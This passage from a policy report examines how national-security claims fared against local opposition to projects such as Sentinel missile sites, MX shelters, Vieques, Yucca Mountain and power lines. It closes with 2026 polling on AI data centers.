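People near city centers had good reason to object. Across 64 metropolitan areas between 1950 and 2010, central neighborhoods beside freeways declined compared with similar ones farther away. Suburban neighborhoods fared better because freeways shortened their residents' trips to work. Brinkman and Lin used a model of Chicago to estimate that neighborhood quality was 18 percent lower right beside a freeway, and that nearly all of this effect disappeared within 2.4 miles. They estimated the total harm at about 5 percent of income, before subtracting the benefits of faster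 commuting. Roughly half of that harm arose because freeways made short local trips harder.

### Why the label did not protect urban highways

The defense label gave Congress one more reason to pass a popular bill and may have made such a large federal share easier to justify. Nobody can measure the label's effect, but the 12-year wait for funding and the failed bill of 1955 suggest that it was small.

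After 1956 the label had little practical force. Under the Cole Act, a company could take land for a pipeline if the president found that the pipeline was needed for defense. The highway act attached no such power to the word "Defense", so California's law on closing streets applied to these highways as to any other road. The federal law on parks had no defense exception either. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Overton Park* mentions defense only in the highway system's name. The government's lawyers argued that the secretary could weigh the park against cost, safety and other factors, and did not claim that the armed forces needed the route.

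Such a claim would have been hard to support, because the label covered all 41,000 miles and so did not show that any one of them was militarily important. A convoy crossing Tennessee could go around Memphis, as Interstate 40 now does on the city's northern beltway. In 1973, Congress wrote a test for withdrawing a segment that asked whether the highway system would still be connected without that segment and required no separate finding about defense.

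Federal money probably did more than the defense label to keep disputed highway projects going. Boston exchanged its planned highways for transit money within a year of the 1973 act, and dozens of other areas followed. Money was not always decisive, though, since Sargent canceled Boston's highways before Congress passed the act. By then opponents also had stronger environmental laws and more experience using them.

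Giving up federal money could also free a state from the rules attached to it. The 1973 act ended federal aid for the San Antonio freeway that had prompted section 4(f), so that section's park rule no longer applied to the project. Texas finished the road without federal money and opened it in 1978.

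## Strategic projects that local opposition stopped

The interstate highways were labeled as defense infrastructure but had little direct military purpose, so the freeway revolts were an easy test of local power. Opponents have also stopped or moved plainly military projects, including missile defense sites near Boston and Chicago and a nuclear missile complex in Utah and Nevada. In both cases the government abandoned the proposed sites but kept a version of the weapon.

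### Sentinel

Sentinel was a planned system of nuclear-armed interceptors that would destroy incoming missiles. It has no connection with today's Sentinel, the LGM-35A, an offensive missile that the Air Force is developing to replace its Minuteman IIIs. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced the original system in September 1967, three months after China tested its first hydrogen bomb. He thought a full defense against the Soviet Union would be futile and would speed up the arms race, but he accepted a small system aimed at China. Spinardi (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*, attributes the decision partly to President Johnson's fear that Republicans would accuse him of allowing an "ABM gap" in the 1968 election. (ABM stands for anti-ballistic missile.)

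The Army chose 17 locations, among them the metropolitan areas of Boston, Chicago, Detroit, Seattle, San Francisco and Los Angeles, according to the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Sentinel-Safeguard* (1973). The main interceptor, Spartan, had a range of hundreds of miles, so it did not need to be next to the city it protected. The Army wanted to put Chicago's missiles in the suburb of Libertyville, but a speaker at a 1969 congressional hearing reported that one of the Army's own experts had agreed that an air base in Wisconsin, about 125 miles to the north, would protect the city equally well against a Chinese attack. Some opponents suspected that the Army wanted nearby sites so that it could later add short-range interceptors for use against the Soviet Union.

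Experts had debated anti-ballistic missiles for years without much public interest. Time's *The ABM* reported in 1969 that the public had become interested partly because the Army had begun to select sites, some in "choice suburban locations". Residents worried about property values and an accidental nuclear explosion. Scientists warned that the bases would be "megaton magnets", drawing Soviet or Chinese warheads toward the cities they were supposed to defend.

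The towns had no veto. Near Boston, the Army planned to put the missiles on an existing National Guard camp, and in September 1968 Congress approved the purchase of land for a large radar. On January 29, 1969, Army engineers held a public meeting at the high school in Reading, Massachusetts, to explain how construction would affect roads, housing and schools. Lang (2015), in *SMDC History*, writes that the Army had found no organized opposition there in the preceding months. But 1,800 people, many from other towns and states, came through a snowstorm and shouted down the speakers.

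Two former advisers to President Kennedy, the scientists George Rathjens and Jerome Wiesner, were in the audience. They and a third former adviser then asked the president's brother, Senator Edward Kennedy, to oppose Sentinel. He wrote to the new defense secretary, Melvin Laird, on January 31. The House Armed Services Committee threatened to block further land purchases unless the administration reviewed the whole plan, according to the Historic American Engineering Record's *Safeguard*. On February 6, eight days after the meeting in Reading, Laird halted construction and land purchases. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, said the purpose was "to pull the teeth of public criticism".

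#### The move to the missile fields

On March 14, Nixon announced a modified system, soon named Safeguard, that would first protect Minuteman missiles in North Dakota and Montana. In the White House's *Press Conference No. 4 of the President of the United States* (1969), Nixon explained that he had moved the sites away from major cities because no system could defend them adequately. Even a heavy defense would leave 30 to 40 million Americans dead, he said, and the Soviet Union might see it as preparation for a first strike. A defense of missile silos could be useful without being perfect, because it only had to save enough missiles for the United States to strike back.

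Nixon did not mention the protests, but four days earlier an aide, Bryce Harlow, had told him that Johnson's version had "no chance whatsoever" in the Senate. In 1967 McNamara had made a similar argument against defending cities from the Soviet Union, and the Army had still picked sites near them. Nixon's strategic reasons may have been sincere, but the sites moved in 1969 because of the suburban opposition and its effect on Congress.

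The scientists had less success against Safeguard. Congress had traditionally relied on government experts for advice about weapons, but in March 1969 outside scientists began to testify in large numbers, and many criticized the system. All four former presidential science advisers opposed it. Officials privately shared some of their doubts. Kissinger told Nixon that month that the administration could claim only that Safeguard would work against limited or accidental attacks and surprise attacks on bombers. An Army analysis later estimated that the first two sites would save only 20 Minuteman missiles from an all-out Soviet strike.

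Harlow had expected the Senate to reject even the modified plan by 58 to 42. Nixon lobbied senators intensively, and on August 6 they split 50 to 50. Vice President Agnew broke the tie in Safeguard's favor, as he did for the Alaska pipeline four years later. Spinardi found little technical difference between Safeguard and Sentinel, so the critics' technical arguments applied to both. Moving the sites probably won some of the votes that saved the program, although Nixon's lobbying and the new emphasis on protecting missiles may have won others.

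Some North Dakotans also opposed the system. Several hundred people attended a meeting against it in Fargo, and Governor William Guy rejected the idea that he should support it for the sake of the state's economy. In May 1970, about 500 protesters gathered at the construction site, where the builders had supplied toilets and a stage, but construction continued. In a 1974 survey of residents and local officials, four out of five said the project had benefited the area overall.

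The full plan called for up to 12 sites, but the Army finished only the one in North Dakota. It abandoned the Montana site after a 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union limited such systems. Congress voted to shut down the North Dakota site almost as soon as it became fully operational in September 1975, after the government had spent more than $30 billion in 2010 dollars. Local opposition clearly caused Sentinel's move, but the treaty and doubts about the technology had more to do with its later reduction and shutdown. The flooded pit that contractors dug for the Boston radar is now the center of a park, according to *Sharpner's Pond Sentinel ABM Site*.

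### The MX missile

By the late 1970s the Defense Department feared that Soviet warheads would soon be accurate enough to destroy most of the Minuteman missiles in their silos. In 1979 President Carter proposed to build 200 larger missiles, called MX, and hide them among 4,600 shelters in the desert valleys of Utah and Nevada. Each missile would have 23 shelters, and trucks would move it among them so that Soviet planners could not tell which one it was in. The Soviet Union would have to hit all 4,600 shelters to be sure of destroying all 200 missiles.

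The MX shelter plan could work only if the Soviet Union had too few warheads to destroy every shelter. The planners relied on limits in an arms treaty that the Senate had not ratified. GAO's *The MX Weapon System* (1981) warned that without a treaty the Soviets could build enough warheads to overcome the system. The United States would then need more missiles, more shelters or a missile defense, so nobody could predict how much land or money the project would take. The Air Force's estimate was already about $34 billion in 1978 dollars, or $70 billion with expected inflation.

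#### Land, water and local power

Estimates of the land required varied widely. Time's *Mormon leaders protest* described an area about the size of New Jersey with 9,000 miles of roads. In an essay for the American Historical Association (2022), the historian Taylor Rose cites an economist who thought the government would have to fence off 25,000 square miles, nearly three times as much. The estimates differ partly in what land they count, because the Air Force had not decided how far to restrict public access between the shelters. Rose also cites an estimate that the project could use 100 billion gallons of water over its lifetime, enough to supply Las Vegas for almost six years. Bradley's *The MX Missile Project* records that residents of Beaver County, Utah, debated how an influx of 12,000 to 105,000 construction workers would affect them.

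The federal government already owned most of the land, so the counties could not use their zoning powers to stop the project. But the Air Force needed Congress to set the land aside for military use by law. It had allowed ten months to obtain the land, which GAO said normally took about three years. It also had to finish an environmental study, and delays in that study had pushed back the choice of a site by eight months. The Air Force wanted the first missiles in place by July 1986, so even a short delay would be serious.

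Many residents initially welcomed the jobs. Nevada's Senator Howard Cannon championed the plan, and the military had long been an important employer in the state. But ranchers feared losing grazing land, and the Western Shoshone, a Native American people, claimed much of the same land under an 1863 treaty. Shoshone activists sued in October 1979. Livestock associations sued in August 1981, arguing that the Interior Department had no authority to cooperate with the Air Force as it had, according to EBSCO. The Great Basin MX Alliance brought ranchers together with environmentalists, miners, academics and state officials. High Country News called the campaign the region's first resounding refusal of a major federal spending project.

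Weapons experts also helped the opponents. The U.S. Senate's *MX Missile Basing Mode* (1980) records testimony from the physicist Sidney Drell and from Herbert Scoville, president of the Arms Control Association. Drell also submitted a statement on carrying the missiles on small submarines instead. Republican senators Paul Laxalt of Nevada and Jake Garn of Utah sent in questions. But a week after the hearing, the House voted 250 to 152 against an amendment that would have kept the Air Force from committing itself to the shelters, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *1980 Scorecard Vote* (1980). By the end of the year, Congress had approved the 4,600-shelter design.

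#### The church's statement

On May 5, 1981, the leaders of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (the Mormon Church) opposed the plan to base MX missiles in the region. About two-thirds of Utahns were members, as were the governor and the state's whole congressional delegation. In their *First Presidency Statement on Basing of MX Missile* (1981), the leaders objected that one part of the country would bear "a highly disproportionate share of the burden" if war came, much as Okinawa's governors later objected to hosting most of the American bases in Japan. They thought the concentration of missiles might invite an attack. They also cited the shortage of water, the influx of workers and the irony of building such a weapon where their ancestors had settled to spread "the gospel of peace".

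The church's leaders deplored the arms race but did not deny that the country needed protection. They asked the government to find "viable alternatives" that would provide it sooner and with fewer hazards. A conservative politician could agree with them without appearing weak on defense. Utah's governor, Scott Matheson, who also opposed the plan, told Time that it would be "pretty tough for the President to ignore this". According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Mormon opposition raises more doubt on MX siting*, he thought the statement had made it less likely that the shelters would be built.

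#### Why Reagan cancelled the shelters

President Reagan cancelled the shelters on October 2, 1981, but kept the missile. In a transcript published by the Reagan Library (1981), he argued that however many shelters the United States built, the Soviet Union could build more missiles, faster and just as cheaply. He cited a panel of experts led by the physicist Charles Townes. When a reporter asked whether Laxalt, a close friend, had persuaded him, Reagan said no.

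Reagan had a real technical case. GAO had described the same weakness in February. The Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study for Congress, had found five workable ways to base the missile, each with serious risks, high costs or other drawbacks. But because no option was clearly better than the others, he could also take politics into account.

There are two reasons to doubt that military considerations alone decided the matter. Rose notes that Reagan made his announcement two weeks after a reportedly bitter meeting with Laxalt and Garn. Reagan also gave a different explanation in November 1982 (Reagan Library, 1982). He called the idea of hiding missiles "fundamentally sound", but said the plan had grown too expensive and that its burden on westerners, in water, land and social disruption, "seemed unreasonable". Ranchers and church leaders had been saying this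 for some time.

Local opposition probably helped to stop the shelters, but we cannot separate its effect from those of the price and the Soviet threat. No court had blocked the plan, and the U.S. Air Force's *M-X Environmental Technical Report* (1981) shows that the Air Force was still working on its final environmental study when Reagan cancelled the shelters.

Reagan next proposed putting 100 missiles in tightly grouped silos in Wyoming. Congress rejected that arrangement, and the Air Force eventually put 50 in existing Minuteman silos there. The program had moved and shrunk to a quarter of its planned size. It also failed to solve the original problem, because the missiles went into the kind of silo the Defense Department had called too vulnerable. The Air Force retired the last of them in 2005.

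### Seafarer

In 1968 the Navy proposed Project Sanguine, a system for sending messages to submarines deep underwater. Only extremely low-frequency radio waves can reach them, and transmitting those waves requires a huge antenna. The original design would have survived a nuclear attack, but its antenna would have covered two-fifths of Wisconsin. Residents protested, partly because they feared that the electromagnetic fields would harm people and wildlife.

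The Navy redesigned the system, renamed it Seafarer and proposed building it in Michigan's Upper Peninsula. No statute gave Governor William Milliken a veto, but defense officials had promised him that they would not build it there over his objection, and in 1977 he objected.

In 1981 Reagan approved a much smaller version, with one transmitter in each state. Wisconsin sued under NEPA, and a federal judge halted the work in 1984, but an appeals court let it resume later that year. The system operated from 1989 to 2004. It could send submarines only short coded messages. It used less land than the original design, but unlike that design it could not be expected to survive a nuclear attack.

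### Vieques

In 1982, the Supreme Court let the Navy keep bombing its range on Vieques even though the Navy had no water-pollution permit. In April 1999, stray bombs from a Marine Corps jet killed David Sanes Rodríguez, a civilian guard at the range. Protesters then camped on the range and stopped the exercises for about a year, until federal agents removed them.

Puerto Ricans on the island have no voting member of Congress and cannot vote for president, but politicians in New York, where many Puerto Rican voters live, supported their campaign to remove the Navy from Vieques. The Navy answered that it had no other range in the Atlantic where ships, aircraft and landing forces could train together with live ammunition. In 2000 President Clinton agreed to let the residents of Vieques vote on whether the Navy should stay, and offered development money if they voted to let it stay. In June 2001,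 before they could vote, President George W. Bush announced that the Navy would leave by May 2003.

After the attacks of September 11, the Navy's supporters had a stronger argument for keeping the Vieques range. Congress cancelled the binding vote and allowed the range to close only if the Navy certified that it could train at least as well elsewhere. The Navy secretary certified this in January 2003, and the Navy left on schedule. It moved the training to other ranges and used more computer simulation. Moving training can start another dispute at the new site. When the Navy stopped bombing the nearby island of Culebra in 1975, after a similar campaign, it had shifted much of that training to Vieques.

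### Yucca Mountain

Yucca Mountain, a ridge on federal land about 80 miles northwest of Las Vegas, is the only one of these sites where the law gave the state a veto. Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, a state could reject a federal repository for highly radioactive waste, but Congress could override the rejection by a simple majority in each house. In 1987 Congress told DOE to study only Yucca Mountain. That year Nevada's legislature created a new county around the site, with no inhabitants, so that the state could tax the project heavily, but the county lasted less than two years.

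In February 2002, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham recommended burying nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, partly on national security grounds. Navy ships produced some of the waste, and he argued that one underground site would be safer from terrorists than the many places around the country that held it. But most of the waste came from civilian power plants and could stay where it was for decades. Nevada's governor, Kenny Guinn, vetoed the site in April. The House voted 306 to 117 to override him, and the Senate followed in July after a procedural vote of 60 to 39.

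Nevada then fought the project by other means. In 2004 a federal appeals court threw out the site's radiation standard because it covered only the first 10,000 years, although the National Academy of Sciences had advised that the greatest danger could come later. State officials refused the project the water rights it needed. Congress had removed Nevada's formal veto with two votes, but it had to fund the project every year. Most importantly, Nevada's Harry Reid became Senate majority leader in 2007 and pressed to end that funding. The Obama administration moved to withdraw the project's license application in 2010, and Congress ended the funding in 2011. No other site replaced it, so the waste has stayed mainly at the power plants.

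### Conditions that recur

| Project | Security claim | Local power | Allies in Washington | Expert dissent | Alternative | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Defense against Chinese missiles | Protest; no veto | Senator Kennedy; House committee controlling land purchases | Strong, including former presidential advisers | Remote missile fields | Moved, then shrank and died |
| MX shelters | Missiles must survive a Soviet attack | Lawsuits and church opposition; no veto | Senators Laxalt and Garn | Strong on cost and vulnerability | Existing silos; submarines | Moved and shrank |
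| Sanguine and Seafarer | Orders must reach submarines | Governor's veto, by federal promise | Members of Congress from the two states | Disputed effects on health and wildlife | Smaller antennas | Moved and shrank |
| Vieques | No equal training range | Occupation of the range; no veto | New York politicians; eventually President Bush | Limited; dispute over other ranges | Mainland ranges and simulation | Range closed; training moved |
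| Yucca Mountain | Safer storage, including Navy waste | State veto, which Congress overrode; water rights | Senator Reid | Strong on geology and long-term safety | Leave waste at power plants | Stalled without a replacement |

In each dispute, opponents found someone in Washington with the power to stop or change the project. A formal veto was neither necessary nor enough. Construction at Reading stopped within eight days of the residents' meeting, though they had no veto. Congress overrode Nevada's veto, but the state prevailed through a senator who could block the money. The farmers at Hanford had no ally in Washington when the Army took their land, and secrecy made one hard to find.

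Officials could also give in without withdrawing the security claim. Nixon still said the country needed missile defense, and Reagan still said it needed the MX, but both changed where the weapons would go and could present the change as better strategy. Expert critics made it easier for politicians to oppose the original plans on military grounds by questioning whether they would work. Expert criticism mattered less at Vieques, where a death and a long occupation by protesters put the Navy under pressure even though few experts disputed the value of the training.

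These five cases were chosen because opponents succeeded, so they cannot prove that these conditions bring success. That would also require counting the projects that went ahead even though the conditions were present. Safeguard went ahead in North Dakota despite expert critics, half the Senate and an unwilling governor. At Henoko in Okinawa, the national government kept building even though opponents could point to other proposed sites and a soft seabed. The conditions may also partly result from a project's weakness. Laxalt and Garn might have found the MX shelters much harder to oppose if the plan had been cheap and experts had agreed that it would work.

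## How much of the outcome the security claim explains

When a project goes ahead after officials have called it vital to defense, the claim may have had little to do with the result. The opponents might have been too weak to stop the project, or the town might have wanted it. Or perhaps the government could have taken the land just as easily for a reservoir. No one can observe what would have happened at Hanford without the war, so the best available test is to compare projects that had a security claim with similar ones that did not.

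### Sites with weak opposition

Officials may avoid building in places that are likely to fight back. The political scientist Daniel Aldrich argues in *Site Fights* (2007) that, from the technically suitable places, they pick those where organized resistance seems weakest. He studied nuclear power plants, dams and airports in Japan and compared them with cases in France and the United States.

His data cover about 500 Japanese cities, towns and villages from 1955 to 1995. The archive entry *Controversial Facilities in Japan, 1955-1995* lists his sources as archives, government surveys, and interviews with activists and officials. He included only places whose geography suited such a facility, so he could compare the places officials chose with others they could have chosen.

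Aldrich measured the strength of local civil society by groups such as fishing and farming cooperatives, whose members feared that a reactor would ruin their sales. In an analysis of close to 200 localities, a locality whose groups lost 80 percent of their strength over time was almost 100 times as likely to get a nuclear plant as one whose groups kept theirs. In Tomari, a village on the northern island of Hokkaido that got three reactors, a third of workers belonged to fishing cooperatives at first, but less than 5 percent still worked in fishing by 1995. Officials did not choose nearby Taisei, where about a quarter of workers continued to fish and farm.

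Aldrich (2008), in *Location, location, location*, found that even after officials had chosen a site, the state was less likely to complete a project where local civil society was stronger.

The figure of 100 compares two extremes. The decline of a fishing cooperative can also mean more than a loss of organization, because a village whose fishermen have left has fewer people who depend on clean water and more who need other jobs. Aldrich (2005) found that worsening employment in farming and fishing made siting more likely, as did the presence of a powerful politician. The pattern also held for nuclear plants and airports but not for dams.

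The same reasoning could explain part of what happened at Hanford. The Army wanted a remote site with few people for safety and secrecy. Such a site also had few opponents, so the weak opposition may have been a side effect of that choice. For Sentinel, by contrast, the Army chose sites near well-connected suburbs and then lost those sites.

Aldrich also found that when people resist, governments usually take land and send in police, and turn to money and persuasion only when broad opposition lasts a decade or more. Japan expropriated land for dams and airports but courted the towns it wanted for nuclear plants. At Kaminoseki, in the southwest, officials told residents that nuclear power was important to Japan's energy security. They also promised millions of dollars for roads, medical facilities and local businesses, and flew residents to see other plants. They never forced anyone to sell.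 The utility expected the plant to be running by 2015, but nobody has built it.

Okinawa fits this argument badly. Opposition to the bases there was broad and lasted for decades, yet the government compelled landowners and governors as well as paying them. The defense treaty may have made the government willing to use force, whereas it would only have bargained over a power plant. This is some evidence that security had an effect of its own, but it is not conclusive. Japan also used police against determined farmers at Narita, a civilian airport, and Okinawans have few votes in national elections.

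### Towns that wanted the weapons

If a town wanted a project, there was no local opposition for a security claim to override. In the 1960s the Air Force buried 1,000 Minuteman nuclear missiles across the Great Plains, mostly on private ranches and farms. *The missile next door* (Heefner, 2012) describes ranchers and farmers who were first attracted by the economic benefits and then found themselves on Soviet target lists. Some became dissenters, while others came to depend on military spending.

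In South Dakota alone, the Air Force needed 150 launch sites, 15 control centers and about 1,732 miles of buried cable. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile* records that this meant agreements with hundreds of landowners. The Air Force first got permission to survey the land, then negotiated for the land and the easements.

South Dakota ranchers formed the Missile Area Landowners Association while the Air Force was acquiring the sites, so a HistoryNet review of Heefner's book oversimplifies when it says that owners gave up the land "with little resistance, if any". Ranchers who complained generally did so about their property and their rights, and didn't dispute that the country needed the missiles. They also knew that the government could condemn the land. When the Air Force removed the South Dakota missiles after the Cold War, ranchers revived the association because they feared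 that blowing up the silos would damage their wells, according to the National Park Service. Heefner found other communities that were reluctant to lose their missiles.

Base closures give clearer evidence of local demand, because the military wanted to leave. A large base may be a county's biggest employer. In 1977 Congress required the Defense Department to give notice and study the effects before closing a major base, and the department closed almost none over the next decade. Members of Congress protected the bases in their own districts even when the department said it no longer needed them.

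Congress finally limited its own ability to interfere with military base closures. Under a 1990 law, which refined a procedure first used in 1988, the Defense Department proposed a list of bases to close and an independent commission reviewed it. The president could accept or reject the whole list but not remove single bases. The closures then went ahead unless both houses of Congress voted against the entire list within 45 days, which they never did in any round through the last one in 2005. The procedure displaced a kind of local veto that towns had exercised through their representatives, and its main justification was saving money.

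Towns could still lobby the commission. In 2005 the department proposed to close Ellsworth Air Force Base, which had once controlled South Dakota's Minuteman missiles. The state's politicians campaigned to save it, and the commission kept it open. The department later asked Congress several times for another round of closures, and Congress refused.

Towns that fought base closures usually argued that their base was vital to national defense, a security claim against the Defense Department itself. The department should have been the more credible judge of what it needed, but jobs and votes often counted for more than its judgment. Many bases and missile fields therefore met no local veto, so their construction is not evidence that a security claim can overcome one.

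### Dams and slum clearance

The government has also forced large numbers of people to move without saying that defense required it. The Tennessee Valley Authority moved nearly 3,000 families to build Norris Dam, completed in 1936. That was about three times as many as the Army later moved for Oak Ridge, on the same river. The law that created the authority mentioned national defense, but in connection with a federal nitrate plant in Alabama. The case for Norris was flood control, navigation and cheap electricity.

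Owners at Norris had less protection than those at Oak Ridge. The authority named a price and did not bargain. If an owner refused, three court-appointed commissioners set the payment, whereas at Oak Ridge the Army had to persuade a jury. The government evidently did not need a wartime security claim to take thousands of farms, or even to take them on terms that favored it.

State vetoes could be overridden in the same way. In the early 1940s an Iowa cooperative wanted to build a hydroelectric dam, and Iowa law required a state permit. The Supreme Court ruled in *First Iowa Hydro-Electric Cooperative v. Federal Power Commission* (1946) that a federal license was enough, because requiring the state permit would have given Iowa a veto over a project that Congress had put under federal control. The ruling depended on Congress's power over navigable rivers and commerce.

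Urban renewal displaced far more people. Under the Housing Act of 1949, the federal government paid most of the cost when cities cleared areas they considered slums. By the mid-1960s cities had forced out at least 300,000 families. In *Berman v. Parker* (1954), the owner of a sound department store in Washington, DC, objected that his building was not a slum. The Supreme Court unanimously let the city's redevelopment agency take it, reasoning that legislators could decide to rebuild a whole district. The Court had deferred just as readily in *Carmack*, the Missouri post office case.

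In most urban renewal projects the city itself wanted the land, so these cases show how little a landowner's refusal counts, but not what it takes to override a city. The Iowa dam is the better comparison for that. Together, the renewal cases and the dam suggest that the government rarely needs a security claim to take land, and that it can sometimes override a state without one.

### Gas pipelines and power lines

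Calling a network strategic has not been enough to override the states. Officials have described both interstate gas pipelines and power lines as essential to the country, but states kept control over the routes of power lines. Congress gave gas companies federal eminent domain in 1947, but it did so on commercial grounds.

Congress tried to change this after a blackout in August 2003 cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 added section 216 to the Federal Power Act. The new section let the Energy Department designate "national interest" corridors where the grid was congested. The department could consider, among other things, whether a corridor would strengthen national defense and homeland security. Inside a corridor, FERC could issue a permit in certain circumstances when a state had not. The permit holder could use eminent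 domain, except on state-owned land. Lawyers call this backstop authority because the state decides first.

One of the circumstances was that a state had "withheld approval" for more than a year. FERC interpreted this to include states that had rejected a power line. According to a law review note by Dorsi, Commissioner Suedeen Kelly dissented, pointing out that none of the 51 comments on the proposed rule had argued for such a power.

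In *Piedmont Environmental Council v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2009), a federal appeals court agreed with her by two votes to one. The majority observed that the other circumstances in the section were narrow, such as a state having no authority to approve the line, and doubted that Congress would have placed a general power to overrule the states among them. Judge William Traxler dissented. According to Troutman Energy Report's *Court Overturns FERC on Backstop Siting Authority* (2009), he thought the words plainly meant that a state had withheld approval if it had not approved a line within a year, for whatever reason.

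Under the decision, a state could keep its veto by rejecting a line promptly. FERC asked the full court to reconsider, arguing in its *Petition of Respondent Federal Energy Regulatory Commission for Rehearing En Banc* that the ruling "significantly" constrained its authority over critical lines, but the court refused. The electricity industry then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, but the government opposed the request in the *Brief for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission in Opposition*, and the Court declined. In 2011 another appeals court threw out the only two corridors the Energy Department had designated, partly because the department had not properly consulted the states.

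Congress reversed the *Piedmont* interpretation in the 2021 infrastructure law, which expressly lets FERC act after a state has denied an application. FERC issued rules for using this power in May 2024. It can act only inside a corridor the Energy Department has designated, so elsewhere a state can still block a power line by refusing it. In December 2024 the department cut its list of possible new corridors from ten to three, and it had still not designated any. Nearly two decades after Congress created the backstop authority, FERC had not issued any permits under it.

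| | Interstate gas pipelines | Interstate power lines |
|---|---|---|
| Defense in the statute | Not required | One reason the Energy Department may consider |
| Who decides first | FERC | The state |
| Where federal eminent domain applies | Along any certified route | Only inside a designated corridor |
| State-owned land | The company can take rights-of-way | The company cannot take it |

The security claim was more prominent in the power-line law, but that law gave the government less power than the gas law did. This is probably partly because of who wanted the change. In 1947, governors whose states were short of gas asked Congress for help, whereas state utility commissions wanted to keep the control over power lines they had held for decades. Gas also had to come from a few distant fields, while many states could generate their own electricity. Because of these differences, the comparison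 cannot isolate the effect of the security claim, but it does show that mentioning defense in a law does not by itself create a strong federal power.

### Whether the claim persuades the public

A security claim might also work by persuading residents, in which case officials would not need to override anyone. An experiment can test this by showing a security argument to randomly chosen people and comparing their answers with those of people who did not see it.

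One such experiment concerned a proposed lithium mine at Thacker Pass, Nevada, which several Native nations, ranchers and environmental groups opposed. In *Pursuing decarbonization along with national security*, Uji, Song and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,368 Nevada residents in early 2022. All read about the growing demand for lithium in electric car batteries. One group read nothing else, while the others also read that the mine would help the climate, reduce dependence on China or bring local jobs. Respondents then rated their support for the mine from 1 to 7. Only the argument about China raised support by a statistically significant amount.

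This is good evidence that a security argument can change minds, but the text about China also included the claim that American carmakers needed to stay competitive. Most respondents would never live beside the mine, though those who lived closer tended to support it more, whatever their reasons.

The results for data centers are less encouraging for officials who rely on such arguments. In Germany, Heering and Voeten (2025), in *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*, reminded some people of "digital sovereignty", the idea that a country should control its own computing. This raised support for building more data centers in Germany generally "only marginally" (Heering 2025). When people compared possible data centers in their own communities, the operator's nationality mattered more than any other feature. They strongly preferred German or European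 companies to American or Chinese ones. Germans evidently cared about control, but a general appeal to it affected their views much less than a concrete fact about who would run the data center.

No one appears to have published a comparable controlled experiment on whether the China argument makes Americans accept a local data center. The closest evidence comes from message tests. In May 2026 the Rainey Center, an American policy group, read eight arguments for data centers to 1,010 registered voters and asked whether each made them more or less likely to support construction. In Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026), the warning that China would win the "AI arms race" scored a net 30 percent, compared with 36 percent for lower property taxes and 35 percent for blue-collar jobs. Such scores probably exaggerate persuasion, because each voter heard one favorable argument after another and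 people often say an argument moved them when it did not.

The China argument did worse when voters had to choose between arguments. Rainey Center's *Jobs Wins the Argument* (2026) reports a second survey, of 1,017 voters that July, which compared arguments in pairs. The arms race argument won 40 percent of its pairings, and the jobs argument won 65 percent. Voters in the May survey were also told that companies might build in other countries, "including China", if the United States built too little. Even so, 48 percent wanted to put local concerns about electricity and water first, and 28 percent wanted to make building easier, with Republicans evenly split between the two.

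Voters may also reject the reasoning behind the security claim. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* found in the summer of 2026 that people who expected AI to hurt the United States in its competition with China outnumbered those who expected it to help by 38 percentage points. People who expect AI to weaken their country's position have little reason to accept a data center on security grounds. Support also depends on what the data center is for. In August 2026, ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* reported that Americans supported data centers for storing government data by a margin of 11 points but opposed those for training AI models by 2 points.

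Who makes the security claim can matter as much as its content. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) reports on a January 2026 poll of 2,093 adults. Among Kamala Harris voters, 49 percent supported building more data centers, but 28 percent did when the question described a push by President Trump to develop AI models. Because that wording introduced both Trump and AI, the drop could reflect dislike of either or both.

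Another randomized study, Clark and Halsey's *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (2026), tested a different kind of message. It surveyed 2,247 registered voters and gave some of them comparisons for a data center's water or electricity use, such as the number of golf courses or homes that would use as much. The comparisons made little difference, and more than 60 percent of each group opposed a data center in their area. If many people judge a data center as a stand-in for the whole AI industry, as the *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (University of Virginia National Security Institute, 2026) suggests, an argument about one building may not address their real objection.

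All these studies asked ordinary people, not the legislators, judges and cabinet secretaries who can displace a local veto.

### What the claim adds

Some projects with a security claim have a fairly close civilian counterpart:

| Obstacle | With a security claim | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers on the site | Oak Ridge: about 1,000 families, who did not know why | Norris Dam: nearly 3,000 families, who did |
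| States that refused pipelines eminent domain | Oil, 1941: a power that lapsed after five years | Gas, 1947: a permanent power |
| Environmental and permit laws | Border barriers, 2005: a secretary can waive any law | Mountain Valley Pipeline, 2023: Congress protected one project's permits |

The government overcame the obstacle in all six cases, so the security claim affected how it did so, not whether it could. The clearest effect was secrecy. A civilian agency could not have hidden a dam's purpose from the families it was moving. Secrecy made it harder for Hanford's farmers to find allies, and it kept the Navy's opponents at West Loch from proving their case.

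A security claim can also save time. At Norris, the reservoir started to fill more than two years after work began in 1933. At Hanford, the Army ordered the last owners out of the core area within five months of gaining possession. Money and wartime urgency explain some of that speed, since civilian agencies could use the same 1931 act to take land quickly. The border waiver is a clearer case, because a secretary ended a court-imposed delay in about two weeks by signing it.

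In court, a security claim adds little when the government condemns land, because judges already defer to almost any official who does so. It matters more when judges decide whether to stop a project that may have broken an environmental law. The Supreme Court deferred to senior officers in the Navy sonar case but not to the transportation secretary in *Overton Park*, though it decided *Overton Park* under a stricter statute.

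The security claim's effect on votes in Congress is harder to isolate. The border waiver passed the Senate easily, but senators who disliked it would have had to vote against money for two wars. A security claim was not always necessary, since 69 senators voted to keep the Mountain Valley section without one. Even with a security claim, Nixon had to move Safeguard away from the suburbs before half the Senate would accept it.

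A security claim also cannot replace a missing legal power, as Truman learned in the steel case. It does not commit later Congresses to keep funding a project, either. Congress approved Yucca Mountain in 2002 and stopped funding it in 2011.

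## AI data centers: which local vetoes were removed and which held

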